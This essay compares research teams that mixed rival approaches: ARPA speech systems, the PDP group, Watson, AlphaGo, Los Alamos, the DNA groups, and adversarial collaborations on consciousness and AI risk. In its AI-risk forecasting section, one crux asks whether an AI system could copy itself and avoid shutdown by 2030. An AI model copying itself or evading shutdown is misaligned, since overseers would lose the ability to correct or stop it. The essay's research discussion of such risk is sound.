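In 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, began a five-year programme on understanding speech and set the same target for every group it funded. Bill Woods, a researcher at the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, described the negotiations in remarks recorded in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975). The agency had asked experts in computing, linguistics, phonetics and speech engineering for a system within three years that could handle 10,000 words, any number of speakers and noisy sound. After a couple of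 days, the experts replied that this was impossible, but that they had a good chance of meeting easier goals in five years.

The experts agreed on a test for the speech system before they had agreed on a method. The test used a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a restricted grammar, a quiet room and a good microphone. The system had to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and use no more than about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech.

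Woods also described an early experiment that influenced the programme, in which people tried to identify speech sounds from spectrograms (pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time). When they saw only a small part of a spectrogram at once, they were wrong about 25% of the time, even though they could list several possibilities. When a computer found words that fitted their partial descriptions and they could also consider grammar and meaning, they identified 96% of the words. The ARPA groups all designed systems that combined several kinds of knowledge.

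Raj Reddy led the work at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, he estimated that the designer of a speech system faced 10 to 15 decisions with 3 to 10 options each, which gave between a million and a hundred million possible designs. The decisions affected one another, making the search landscape rugged, so his group could not test them one at a time. Instead, it built several complete systems and expected to throw most of them away.

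The first two systems, Hearsay-I (1972) and Dragon (1974), came from different schools. Hearsay-I followed symbolic AI, with separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning that proposed and tested guesses. In Dragon, James Baker represented all the permitted sentences as paths through one network of probabilities, and the computer searched every path. His method was much like the statistical approach of IBM's speech group. Over a range of tasks, Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, but it was 5 to 10 times slower. Because each school had its own system, neither had to persuade the other before starting work.

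### Hearsay-II and Harpy

The group then developed two more systems. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes independent programs, called knowledge sources, that communicated through a shared store called the blackboard. One program might propose words that matched the syllables found so far, while another predicted which words could come next. Each proposal had a rating, and a scheduler gave computing time to the most promising work. When a speaker asked a database of documents "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", the system also considered phrases beginning "Are Reddy and" before it chose the right sentence.

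This design let a phonetician and a linguist contribute without accepting, or even knowing, each other's theories. The group developed about 40 knowledge sources, each written by one or two people. But the first complete set, in January 1976, got more than 90% of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words, and the group had to replace it with a substantially different set by September.

Bruce Lowerre and Reddy designed the other system, Harpy, after studying which choices had made Hearsay-I and Dragon successful. Like Dragon, Harpy combined the grammar, the pronunciation of each word and how neighbouring words run together into a single network, which took 13 hours to compile. To recognise a sentence, Harpy went through the recording one short segment at a time. It kept the best path so far and any others with nearly as good a score, and dropped the rest. This method, called beam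 search, typically checked only about 3% of the network.

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Average number of possible next words | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II, simpler grammar | 22 | 1 | 33 | 9% | 85 |
| Hearsay-II, harder grammar | 22 | 1 | 46 | 26% | 85 |
| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
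| System Development Corporation | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy clearly met the target. Hearsay-II's 9% error rate reflects two mistakes in only 22 sentences, and a third would have raised it to 14%. Reddy reports a 16% error rate on about 100 sentences from the training data, so Hearsay-II probably fell slightly short.

Only the two Carnegie Mellon systems are directly comparable, because they shared a task and test data. The other systems' tasks could differ in difficulty, because ARPA had fixed the size of the vocabulary but not how many words could come next at any point in a sentence. HWIM usually had to choose among about six times as many words as Harpy.

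Erman, Reddy and their co-authors give three likely reasons for Harpy's greater accuracy. It was efficient enough to keep more possibilities open, it had better rules for the joins between words, and its builders had tested and tuned it much more. Tuning was easier partly because they had fixed Harpy's structure earlier, while the Hearsay-II group was still replacing knowledge sources late in the programme. The arrangement that let specialists work without agreeing thus left less time for tuning. Erman and colleagues also observe that once researchers find a satisfactory method for a problem, they can build it in directly and may no longer need a flexible system like Hearsay-II.

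Combining schools helped at Carnegie Mellon, since Harpy's single network came from Dragon. But Baker, who created Dragon, had moved to IBM before Harpy's first demonstration. Lowerre had already worked on improving Dragon, so he needed the rival school's program more than he needed one of its members on his team.

### The Parallel Distributed Processing group

The group that revived neural networks in the 1980s formed at the University of California, San Diego, in 1982 around the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The contributors to its two-volume book, *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), also included the mathematician Ronald Williams; Paul Smolensky, who had trained in physics; and Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA.

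Their disciplines contributed a good deal. For example, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, a physicist turned neuroscientist, used a formula from the physics of heat to design a network called the Boltzmann machine. Under this formula, a system at temperature *T* is in a particular state of energy *E* with a probability proportional to e^(−*E*/*T*). Hinton and Sejnowski gave each state of the network an "energy" that was low when its units fitted together well, so the network would spend most of its time in good solutions but could still escape from poor ones.

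The members of this team had widely varied expertise, but they all belonged to one school, connectionism. They disagreed about many things, and in 1989 Crick complained that the brain was unlikely to learn by the group's main training method. But they tended to settle questions by simulating a network and comparing its behaviour with people's.

The group still borrowed from symbolic AI. Erman and colleagues mention that in 1976 Rumelhart proposed a model of human reading based on Hearsay-II. He and McClelland later built a network model of reading in which letters and words strengthened or weakened one another.

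A believer in explicit rules might have noticed a problem with one of the book's best-known chapters. Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to produce the past tenses of English verbs. Like a child, it first got common irregular verbs right, then began to make mistakes such as "goed", and later recovered. They concluded that a learner could behave as if it knew the rule for adding "-ed" without storing any such rule. In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince pointed out that the mistakes had appeared because Rumelhart and McClelland suddenly increased the training set from 10 verbs, most of them irregular, to 420, most of them regular. Children experience no such jump. The network also produced some very odd forms, such as "membled" instead of "mailed".

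A colleague from the rival school could probably have raised these points before publication. But Pinker and Prince found them by reading the book, and connectionists responded within a few years with models that did not depend on a sudden change in the training set.

### IBM's Watson

In early 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues cover almost any subject and often contain puns. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, writes that his team assumed from the start that no single algorithm would be enough. Different people therefore wrote competing programs, and Watson combined their results. The finished system used more than 100 techniques for analysing clues, finding possible answers and scoring the evidence.

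IBM trained Watson on past questions to learn how much weight each score deserved. In a simplified version, the computer adds up the weighted scores to get a total *z* and converts it into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Ferrucci describes a clue about a newspaper headline. The clue asked what had ended in 1918 and deserved an exclamation mark. An early version of Watson answered "a sentence", but the right answer was the First World War. Suppose that *z* = −3 + 2*w* + *t* + 3*d*, where *w* is a score for word association, *t* is a score for the type of answer, and *d* is a score for matching the date.

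| Possible answer | Word association | Type of answer | Date | *z* | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| World War I | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

Without the date score, the confidence in "World War I" would be only 0.15, and "a sentence" would rank first. These numbers are invented, but the team did improve Watson's handling of dates after this mistake. The person who writes the new program doesn't have to persuade the others that dates matter, because training gives the program's score a large weight only if it helps.

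Watson did much better than IBM's previous system. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that the previous system, which four people had developed over six years, was right about 33% of the time in a government evaluation with simpler questions. By the end of 2008, Watson was right about 70% of the time on the 70% of *Jeopardy!* questions it was most confident about. By 2010 it performed at the level of past winners, who typically answered 40% to 50% of the questions and got 85% to 95% of those right.

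Watson's team was partly mixed. It combined logical reasoning and explicit knowledge with statistical methods, and Ferrucci had a background in automated reasoning. But every member had to accept weighting each contribution statistically, so a logician who thought reasoning should determine the answer would have had to set that belief aside in practice.

Ferrucci put the people writing these programs in one room without partitions, where everyone knew what everyone else was doing. He reports that a few people who were used to working mainly alone could not adjust and left, but he does not mention any disagreement about theory. The team still had some delays. More than two years in, Watson took about two hours to answer a question, and engineers had to reduce this to a few seconds.

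### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined methods from three traditions to play the board game Go. Tree search, in which a program explores possible sequences of moves, goes back to early symbolic AI. Deep networks came from connectionism, and learning by playing came from reinforcement learning.

David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues described the system in 2016. They first trained a "policy network" on about 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of it by having it play against versions of itself, and the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Finally, they used positions from this self-play to train a "value network", which estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo chose a move as follows:

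1. It followed a line of play from the current position. At each step it picked the move with the highest *Q* + *cP*/(1 + *N*), where *Q* is the average result of that move so far, *P* is the probability the policy network gave it, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it and *c* sets the size of the bonus.
2. When it reached a new position, it evaluated it in two ways. The value network estimated the winner, and a fast, simple program played the game out to the end. AlphaGo averaged the two results.
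3. It used this average to update *Q* for every move on the line.
4. After many thousands of repetitions, it played the move it had tried most often.

Suppose *c* is 1. Move X has a *Q* of 0.50, a *P* of 0.6 and three tries, so it scores 0.50 + 0.6/4 = 0.65. Move Y has a *Q* of 0.55, a *P* of 0.1 and one try, so it scores 0.60. The search tries X next because the network gave it a higher *P*. If *Q* stays the same, X's score falls to 0.55 after 11 tries, and by then the search has switched to Y. The network's estimate therefore guides the search at first, but results gradually outweigh it.

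AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In a direct test of combining methods, the version that averaged both evaluations won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one.

"Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search" reports that AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained on human games than with the stronger copy refined through self-play. It suggests that this was because people choose a more varied set of promising moves.

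These methods came from different schools, but the people using them were hardly rivals. Silver had combined reinforcement learning with tree search in his doctoral research, and Huang had written a leading older-style Go program before joining DeepMind. The team could settle most design questions by having two versions play each other a few hundred times.

### What AlphaGo Zero removed

In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which was simpler than earlier versions of AlphaGo and played better. It learned without human games, starting from random moves, and its input was only the stones on the board instead of features that people had designed. The researchers merged AlphaGo's two networks into one and dropped the fast program that played games to the end. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

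It still used the three schools' main methods, tree search, deep networks and reinforcement learning, although DeepMind had removed human knowledge and some techniques. It joined the methods more closely, because the network learned to predict the moves that the search would choose, which improved the next search. A later version was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 400-point difference means odds of about ten to one. Without search, it was weaker than the system that beat Lee, which was rated 3,739.

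Carnegie Mellon's speech research followed a similar course. Harpy drew on earlier systems and was simpler than Hearsay-II. Watson's many scoring programs have also given way to something simpler, a single large language model that can answer most such questions. This suggests that variety matters more for a first success than for the final design. Early on, nobody knows which parts are necessary, but once a system works, researchers can try removing some.

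Backgammon is a counterexample, because the simple design came first and additions improved it. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro at IBM trained a network called TD-Gammon by having it play itself, and the first version learned to play well with almost no built-in knowledge of strategy. He then added hand-designed features and a short search, which brought it close to the best human players. Backgammon may have been easier to learn through self-play because the dice lead players into many different positions.

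### Whether a shared score replaced agreement

| Group | What it combined | How people settled disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth | Schools, for one summer | They mostly did not need to |
| Carnegie Mellon | Schools, in separate systems | Error rates and speed |
| Parallel Distributed Processing | Disciplines | Simulations, compared with human behaviour |
| Watson | Techniques, and to some extent schools | Accuracy on past quiz questions |
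| AlphaGo | Techniques from three schools | Games between versions |

None of the five cases is a clear example of committed rivals building one system together. The schools differed most sharply at Carnegie Mellon, but there they built separate systems. Watson and AlphaGo each came from one team whose members were willing to use one another's methods.

The three groups that built a successful system from different approaches all had a numerical score that everyone accepted, so they could keep a component without agreeing on why it worked. The score did not change people's theories. After Harpy won, Erman and colleagues still expected Hearsay-II's design to be more useful for problems that needed more complex kinds of knowledge.

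A shared target was not enough in another part of the ARPA programme. SRI International and the System Development Corporation (SDC) agreed to build one system, with SRI responsible for grammar and meaning and SDC for sound. Walker explains in *Research on Speech Understanding and Related Areas at SRI* that SDC lost its computer shortly after they had put the system together, so they could never test it properly. SRI had to simulate the sound component, and the best version of its system then identified 73% of sentences. Walker also thought advances in the components mattered more for the future than one system's success in meeting the target. This is weak evidence against shared scores, because the project failed mostly through the loss of the computer.

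Dragon is a better counterexample. When Lowerre and Reddy built Harpy, they kept Dragon's single network but left out its probabilities for moving from one point to the next. Harpy met ARPA's target without them, so by that measure the simplification was sensible. But in the 1980s most speech researchers adopted models with such probabilities, estimated from large amounts of data, and the approach dominated the field for decades. The 1976 score could not measure how useful a component would become once researchers had more data and faster computers.

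A team can also judge its system by the wrong measure. When DeepMind's researchers compared AlphaGo Zero with a similar network trained on human games, the human-trained network was better at predicting experts' moves but worse at winning, so a team that looked only at prediction would have kept the weaker player. After one scientist sorted Watson's test questions by date, Ferrucci's team found that Watson did worse on questions written after 2002, when the show's writers had made them more playful. The average over all years had made Watson look better prepared than it was.

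It is unclear from the record how much of the effect came from the score and how much from the person in charge. Reddy and Ferrucci each led their project for years, and could decide what to build next when the numbers were unclear. A score is also much easier to find for Go, where everyone agrees who won, than for general intelligence. A mixed team building AGI would first have to agree on which tasks matter most. Difficulty agreeing on this kept participants in the 2009 workshop from proposing a contest.

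## Cases from physics, molecular biology and consciousness science

The physicists who built the first atomic bombs had an unusually clear test of success, which was whether the bomb exploded, but they still disagreed about how to build one. Molecular biologists and consciousness researchers have had deeper disagreements, and some have tried to settle them under written rules.

### Two bomb designs at Los Alamos

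The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, opened in spring 1943 under J. Robert Oppenheimer. Its physicists had to bring together enough uranium-235 or plutonium for an explosive chain reaction before a stray neutron could start the reaction early and ruin the explosion. In the gun design, a cannon fires one piece of the material into another. In the implosion design, explosives surround a ball of material and squeeze it from all sides. Implosion is much faster, but it works only if the squeeze is very even. Artillery was a mature technology, and nobody yet knew how to make explosives squeeze that evenly, so the gun became the main project.

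According to *Implosion becomes the key to the 'gadget'*, the physicist Robert Serber mentioned implosion in his introductory lectures that April as one of several ideas that nobody had analysed carefully. Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), took it up enthusiastically, and Oppenheimer agreed to a small programme. Neddermeyer's group ran its experiments on a nearby mesa and at an explosives laboratory in Pennsylvania.

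Later that year the mathematician John von Neumann, who had studied explosives for the armed forces, helped Neddermeyer win the argument. He showed that an even implosion would put the plutonium under so much pressure that a bomb would need less of it, and that the plutonium would not have to be extremely pure. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Oppenheimer then gave the job of perfecting implosion to George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and explosives expert. Neddermeyer did not get along with his superior, the naval officer William Parsons, so Kistiakowsky worked with the implosion scientists instead. Work on the idea continued despite the quarrel because Oppenheimer, as director, could move it to someone else.

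By March 1944 Parsons's group was testing two bomb models with B-29 aircraft. One model, Thin Man, was a plutonium gun. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium made in a reactor would partly turn into plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons on its own, and measurements on plutonium from a reactor in Tennessee confirmed this. Those neutrons would make the two pieces of plutonium in a gun melt before they came together. The project's leaders gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July, according to Atomic Archive.

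Without implosion, all the plutonium from the new reactors at Hanford, Washington, would have been useless. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, notes that the army could otherwise expect only one uranium bomb by August 1945 and one or two more by the end of the year. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory that same month. Robert Bacher led a division that experimented with implosion and designed the bomb, and Kistiakowsky led another that developed the explosives. Groups in Bacher's division worked in parallel on several ways of observing an implosion, including X-rays, magnetic measurements and radioactive sources. Neddermeyer led one of these groups.

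The laboratory froze the design of the uranium gun in February 1945 and, as OSTI explains, was confident enough in it to skip a full test. It approved an implosion design in March and tested it on 16 July, almost exactly a year after abandoning the plutonium gun. The United States used both kinds of bomb against Japanese cities that August.

Neddermeyer and Parsons accepted the same nuclear physics, so they did not belong to different schools of thought, and one measurement was enough to end the case for the plutonium gun. Los Alamos is therefore better evidence for hedging between designs than for mixing schools. Its most useful lesson may be that the hedge needed only a few people at first. The implosion programme had been running for 15 months when the laboratory suddenly needed it in July 1944. Had it started only then, it would probably have finished after the war.

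### Several ways to enrich uranium

The Manhattan Project, which included Los Alamos, hedged on a much larger scale in producing uranium-235. This isotope makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so the project had to separate atoms by a tiny difference in weight. Ernest Lawrence's group in California used magnets. A group at Columbia University forced a uranium gas through barriers with microscopic holes, and Jesse Beams in Virginia spun the gas in centrifuges. In 1942 nobody could tell which method would work first, so the scientists in charge recommended developing all of them, along with reactors for plutonium. They dropped the centrifuge at the end of that year.

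Another method survived outside the project, where Philip Abelson was using heat to separate uranium isotopes for the US Navy, which hoped to power submarines with uranium. In spring 1944 Oppenheimer realised that Abelson's method could not produce bomb material by itself but could supply slightly enriched uranium to the other plants. The army quickly built a plant for about $16 million, compared with roughly $500 million for each of the two main plants. By spring 1945 all three methods were working in sequence.

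Rival methods rarely combine so easily. Here, each plant's product was the next plant's raw material, so the groups behind the plants did not have to agree on a design. The Navy also had its own reasons to fund Abelson's work outside the main project, so an approach that the project had neglected was ready when the project needed it.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. Its leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so they saved time by paying for several methods at once. An ordinary team usually has more time than money and would have to try methods one at a time. Even the Manhattan Project could not pursue every method, and the centrifuge it abandoned later became the standard way to enrich uranium. An ordinary team can more realistically copy the first months of the implosion programme, when a director protected a few people's work on a design that most of their colleagues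 did not expect to use.

### Three groups and the structure of DNA

In the early 1950s three groups were trying to work out the structure of DNA, and no director could divide the work between them.

| Group | Training | How they approached the problem | Working relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge: James Watson and Francis Crick | Genetics (Watson), physics (Crick) | Building scale models that fitted the rules of chemistry and other people's data | Close, with constant blunt criticism |
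| King's College London: Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins | Physical chemistry (Franklin), physics (Wilkins) | Taking X-ray pictures of DNA fibres and measuring them | Poor, and they worked apart |
| Caltech: Linus Pauling and Robert Corey | Chemistry | Building models, as they had done successfully for proteins | Good, with Pauling in the lead |

X-rays scatter from the repeating parts of a molecule and leave a pattern of spots. A researcher can calculate distances and symmetries from the pattern but cannot read the structure directly from it. Franklin wanted to get as far as she could by calculation before anyone built a model. Pauling, at Caltech, thought a good chemist could guess the structure and then check it against the pictures, and Watson and Crick copied his approach at Cambridge. This difference is closer to one between schools than the choice of bomb designs was, because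 Franklin disagreed with both the Caltech and Cambridge groups about what counted as progress.

The trouble at King's began when John Randall, the head of the laboratory, told Franklin that the X-ray work on DNA would be hers, while Wilkins expected her to join his own project. Franklin and Wilkins eventually split the work, each studying a different form of the molecule, and hardly spoke.

In November 1951 Watson and Crick built a model of DNA with three chains and the phosphate groups in the middle. They invited the King's researchers to see it, and Franklin quickly pointed out that the phosphates had to be on the outside and that the model contained far too little water. The head of the Cambridge laboratory then told Watson and Crick to leave DNA to King's. Pauling and Corey, at Caltech, relied on old X-ray pictures and made a similar mistake. Early in 1953 they published a model that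 also had three chains with the phosphates in the middle. At Cambridge, a critic from another laboratory had stopped the wrong model within a day, before it was published.

The Cambridge laboratory let Watson and Crick try again because of Pauling's attempt. Wilkins showed Watson a particularly clear X-ray picture that Franklin's student Raymond Gosling had taken. Crick's colleague Max Perutz gave them a report from King's that contained some of Franklin's measurements. The measurements showed a kind of symmetry that Crick had met in his research on proteins, and he saw that it meant DNA's two chains run in opposite directions.

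The model also depended on Jerry Donohue, a visiting chemist who had worked with Pauling and shared an office with Watson and Crick. He told Watson that the textbooks showed DNA's bases in the wrong chemical form. With the correct shapes, Watson could fit the bases together in pairs, and he and Crick finished the model in early March. Donohue is the best example here of someone inside a group exposing an assumption its members had not questioned. He could do so because he knew more chemistry than they did, and he had no objection to building models.

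Singer and Garzino Demo use the discovery of DNA's structure to illustrate how complementary strengths allow a team to find what none of its members could have found alone. The strengths were complementary, but they were split between two laboratories about 50 miles apart. Franklin and Wilkins were in the same group, which had the best data but combined their abilities badly. One person could probably also have found the structure alone. Franklin's notes show that she had reached a two-chain structure by late February 1953, and Crick later guessed that she would have needed only weeks or months more.

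Historians now see the two laboratories more as partners than they once did. *What Rosalind Franklin truly contributed to the discovery of the structure of DNA* (Cobb and Comfort, 2023) calls Franklin "an equal member of a quartet" with Wilkins, Watson and Crick. Their evidence includes a letter and an unpublished news article from 1953, both previously overlooked according to the University of Manchester's *Rosalind Franklin’s contribution to the discovery of DNA structure highlighted* (2023). Cobb and Comfort conclude that nobody stole Franklin's data and that she knowingly collaborated (Science News, *What was Rosalind Franklin’s true role*). The quartet still published separately, in three papers that appeared together in *Nature* in April 1953: one by Watson and Crick, one by Wilkins and two colleagues, and one by Franklin and Gosling (Why Evolution Is True, *Cobb and Comfort on Rosalind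 Franklin’s contributions*, 2023).

The discovery is therefore good evidence for having different approaches across a field whose groups exchange data and criticism. It gives little support for putting people with different methods on one team, and the experience at King's is weak evidence against doing so before settling who is responsible for what.

### Kahneman's rules for opponents

The King's and Cambridge groups exchanged data by chance and through friends. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wanted scientific opponents to work together more deliberately. He disliked the usual sequence of critique, reply and rejoinder in journals, where hardly anyone admits a mistake, and he promoted an alternative that he called adversarial collaboration. In its full form it works roughly as follows:

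1. The opponents choose a neutral arbiter.
2. They design a study that both sides accept as a fair test.
3. Before seeing any data, each side records what it expects and how it would interpret a result that went against it.
4. The arbiter runs the study or keeps control of the data.
5. They publish the results together, adding separate comments if they still disagree.

The third step matters most, because people are good at finding reasons why an unwelcome result does not count.

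Researchers had tried something similar to adversarial collaboration before Kahneman named it. In 1988 Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, with Edwin Locke as mediator, published joint experiments on whether people perform better when they help to set their own goals. In earlier experiments, Erez had found that they do, and Latham had not. Their results turned out to differ because Latham's team had explained the goals it assigned, while Erez's had given people curt instructions.

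Kahneman's own attempt was less conclusive. In 2001 he and Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, studied a common error in judging probability. After reading a description of an outspoken woman, many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Hertwig argued that the error disappears if the question asks clearly enough about numbers of people. The first results favoured Kahneman. Hertwig then suggested another explanation and they ran more experiments, but they still interpreted the results differently.

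### A test of two theories of consciousness

The largest adversarial collaboration so far concerns how the brain produces conscious experience. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory think a person becomes conscious of something when the brain amplifies the information and broadcasts it widely. They think the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part in this. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) think consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and they expect to find it mainly towards the back of the brain. The two sides are rival schools of thought because they disagree about what consciousness is as well as where it occurs.

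The main supporters of both theories and a group of neutral researchers, together called the Cogitate Consortium, agreed on a design. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), including theorists from both sides, recorded the predictions in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Neutral teams collected and analysed all the data.

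The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, which stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured brain activity in 120 people with magnetic resonance imaging and in 102 with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. The study tested three main predictions.

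| Question | Workspace theory predicted | IIT predicted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | The front must hold it | Mostly the back, with nothing added by the front | Both held the category; only the back reliably held the orientation |
| What happens while an image stays on the screen? | A short burst at the front when it appears and another when it goes | Activity at the back for as long as it stays | Some lasting activity at the back, but no second burst at the front |
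| Which areas synchronise? | The front and specialised visual areas, briefly | Visual areas at the back, throughout | Neither pattern, by the agreed measure |

The electrode recordings gave the clearest results. A computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using activity at the back of the brain, and with about 70% accuracy using activity at the front. Guessing would give 50%. Of the 657 electrodes at the back, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the image. None of the 655 at the front showed the predicted pair of bursts, although many responded strongly when the image appeared. Workspace theory therefore failed the second prediction. IIT passed it under the agreed rules, but information about a face's orientation faded after half a second while the face was still visible. IIT failed most clearly on the third prediction, because the researchers found no sustained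 synchrony at the back of the brain.

Supporters of IIT replied that the first two results favoured their theory. They attributed the third to poor coverage, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies, and objected that the final analysis had selected electrodes less strictly than the registered plan required. Supporters of workspace theory published their own reading of the data, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes. They could point to the information about categories at the front of the brain, and to an additional analysis that matched their third prediction using a different measure of connection.

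Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to "weigh the evidence themselves". They had foreseen part of the difficulty, which was that nobody could directly test the mathematical core of either theory. They instead tested claims about where in the brain each process occurs, which a theorist can revise without giving up the core.

Agreeing on a test did not keep the wider dispute polite either. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the debate as acrimonious at times, with a low point in 2023. That year, after the first results became public, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience.

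One supporter of IIT, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, did publicly concede a bet. In 1998 he had bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* links his concession to the results of this collaboration. Koch conceded the bet without abandoning IIT, probably because the bet had a deadline and a stated condition.

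The two sides are also still working together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests planned in monkeys and mice, and its authors again include supporters of both theories. Animal studies could record from parts of the brain that the patients' electrodes rarely reached, which would test the main excuse made for IIT.

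### Forecasters who disagreed about AI catastrophe

Another adversarial collaboration dealt with a dispute that no experiment could settle soon. For the study reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. It defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and others with knowledge of AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in predicting events, and two were subject experts.

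*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023. It included an online forum, question sessions with AI experts and about 35 moderated video calls between sceptics and worried participants. In the calls, each person had to summarise the other's view. Then they looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

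| | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The discussions did little to produce even this small convergence. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to recent AI progress. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began. Among the sceptics, the mean estimate fell slightly, from 0.54% to 0.46%, although the median rose.

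Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each group's list of the other side's best arguments was similar to that side's own list. This counts against the idea that rival schools disagree only because they misunderstand each other, though a person may be able to summarise an argument without appreciating its strength.

Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. The groups and the researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the best 33. One of the strongest was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

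Simple arithmetic accounts for part of this. If a person's beliefs are consistent, their present estimate equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold after learning the answer. Suppose a question has a 20% chance of a "yes", and a worried participant would move to 6.2% after a "yes" and 29.7% after a "no". The average is

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A sceptic who starts at 0.1% has much less room to move. They cannot expect more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, moving from 0.1% to 25% (from odds of 1 to 999 to odds of 1 to 3) would require evidence about 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not, which a good conversation rarely provides.

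The deeper disagreement was about the more distant future and what counts as evidence. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. Background assumptions like these divide schools of thought, and here both groups had stated theirs openly and still held them.

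Later evidence has not settled whom to trust. The sceptics came from an earlier tournament with 169 participants, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on its first 38 resolved questions. Both superforecasters and subject experts underestimated AI progress on four measures, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much risk they expected by 2100.

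### Agreeing on a test and agreeing on a decision

People who take part in adversarial collaborations mostly think they are worthwhile. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 researchers and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 such projects. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, especially at the start, but thought the results were better. Serious conflicts were rare. Participants rarely abandoned their original theories, but often came away with a more nuanced understanding of the problem.

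All of the respondents came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, so the survey probably overstates how pleasant and productive the method is. Their remarks are still some of the most direct evidence that rivals expose hidden assumptions. One researcher learned that a choice in their own team's analysis had caused much of the conflict with the other side's model. Another said that having to justify every choice revealed which ones an outsider might find arbitrary. Latham and Erez's long dispute likewise resulted from differences in how they gave instructions.

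These rules work best when the disagreement comes from a difference in method that a joint experiment can isolate. They helped much less with the disagreements among Cogitate's theorists and among the AI forecasters, which rested on broader commitments. Those projects produced shared data, recorded predictions and a clearer account of the dispute, but no common view. The consciousness researchers could accept this outcome because each laboratory was able to keep working on its own theory.

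A team building a single system would also need a rule for acting while its members still disagree. Oppenheimer had the authority to reorganise Los Alamos in July 1944 whether or not Parsons supported implosion. A director of a mixed team could combine that authority with Kahneman's third step by having the members agree, before an experiment, on what the team will build after each possible result. Members can keep this agreement without changing their minds, and everyone can see whether they have kept it.

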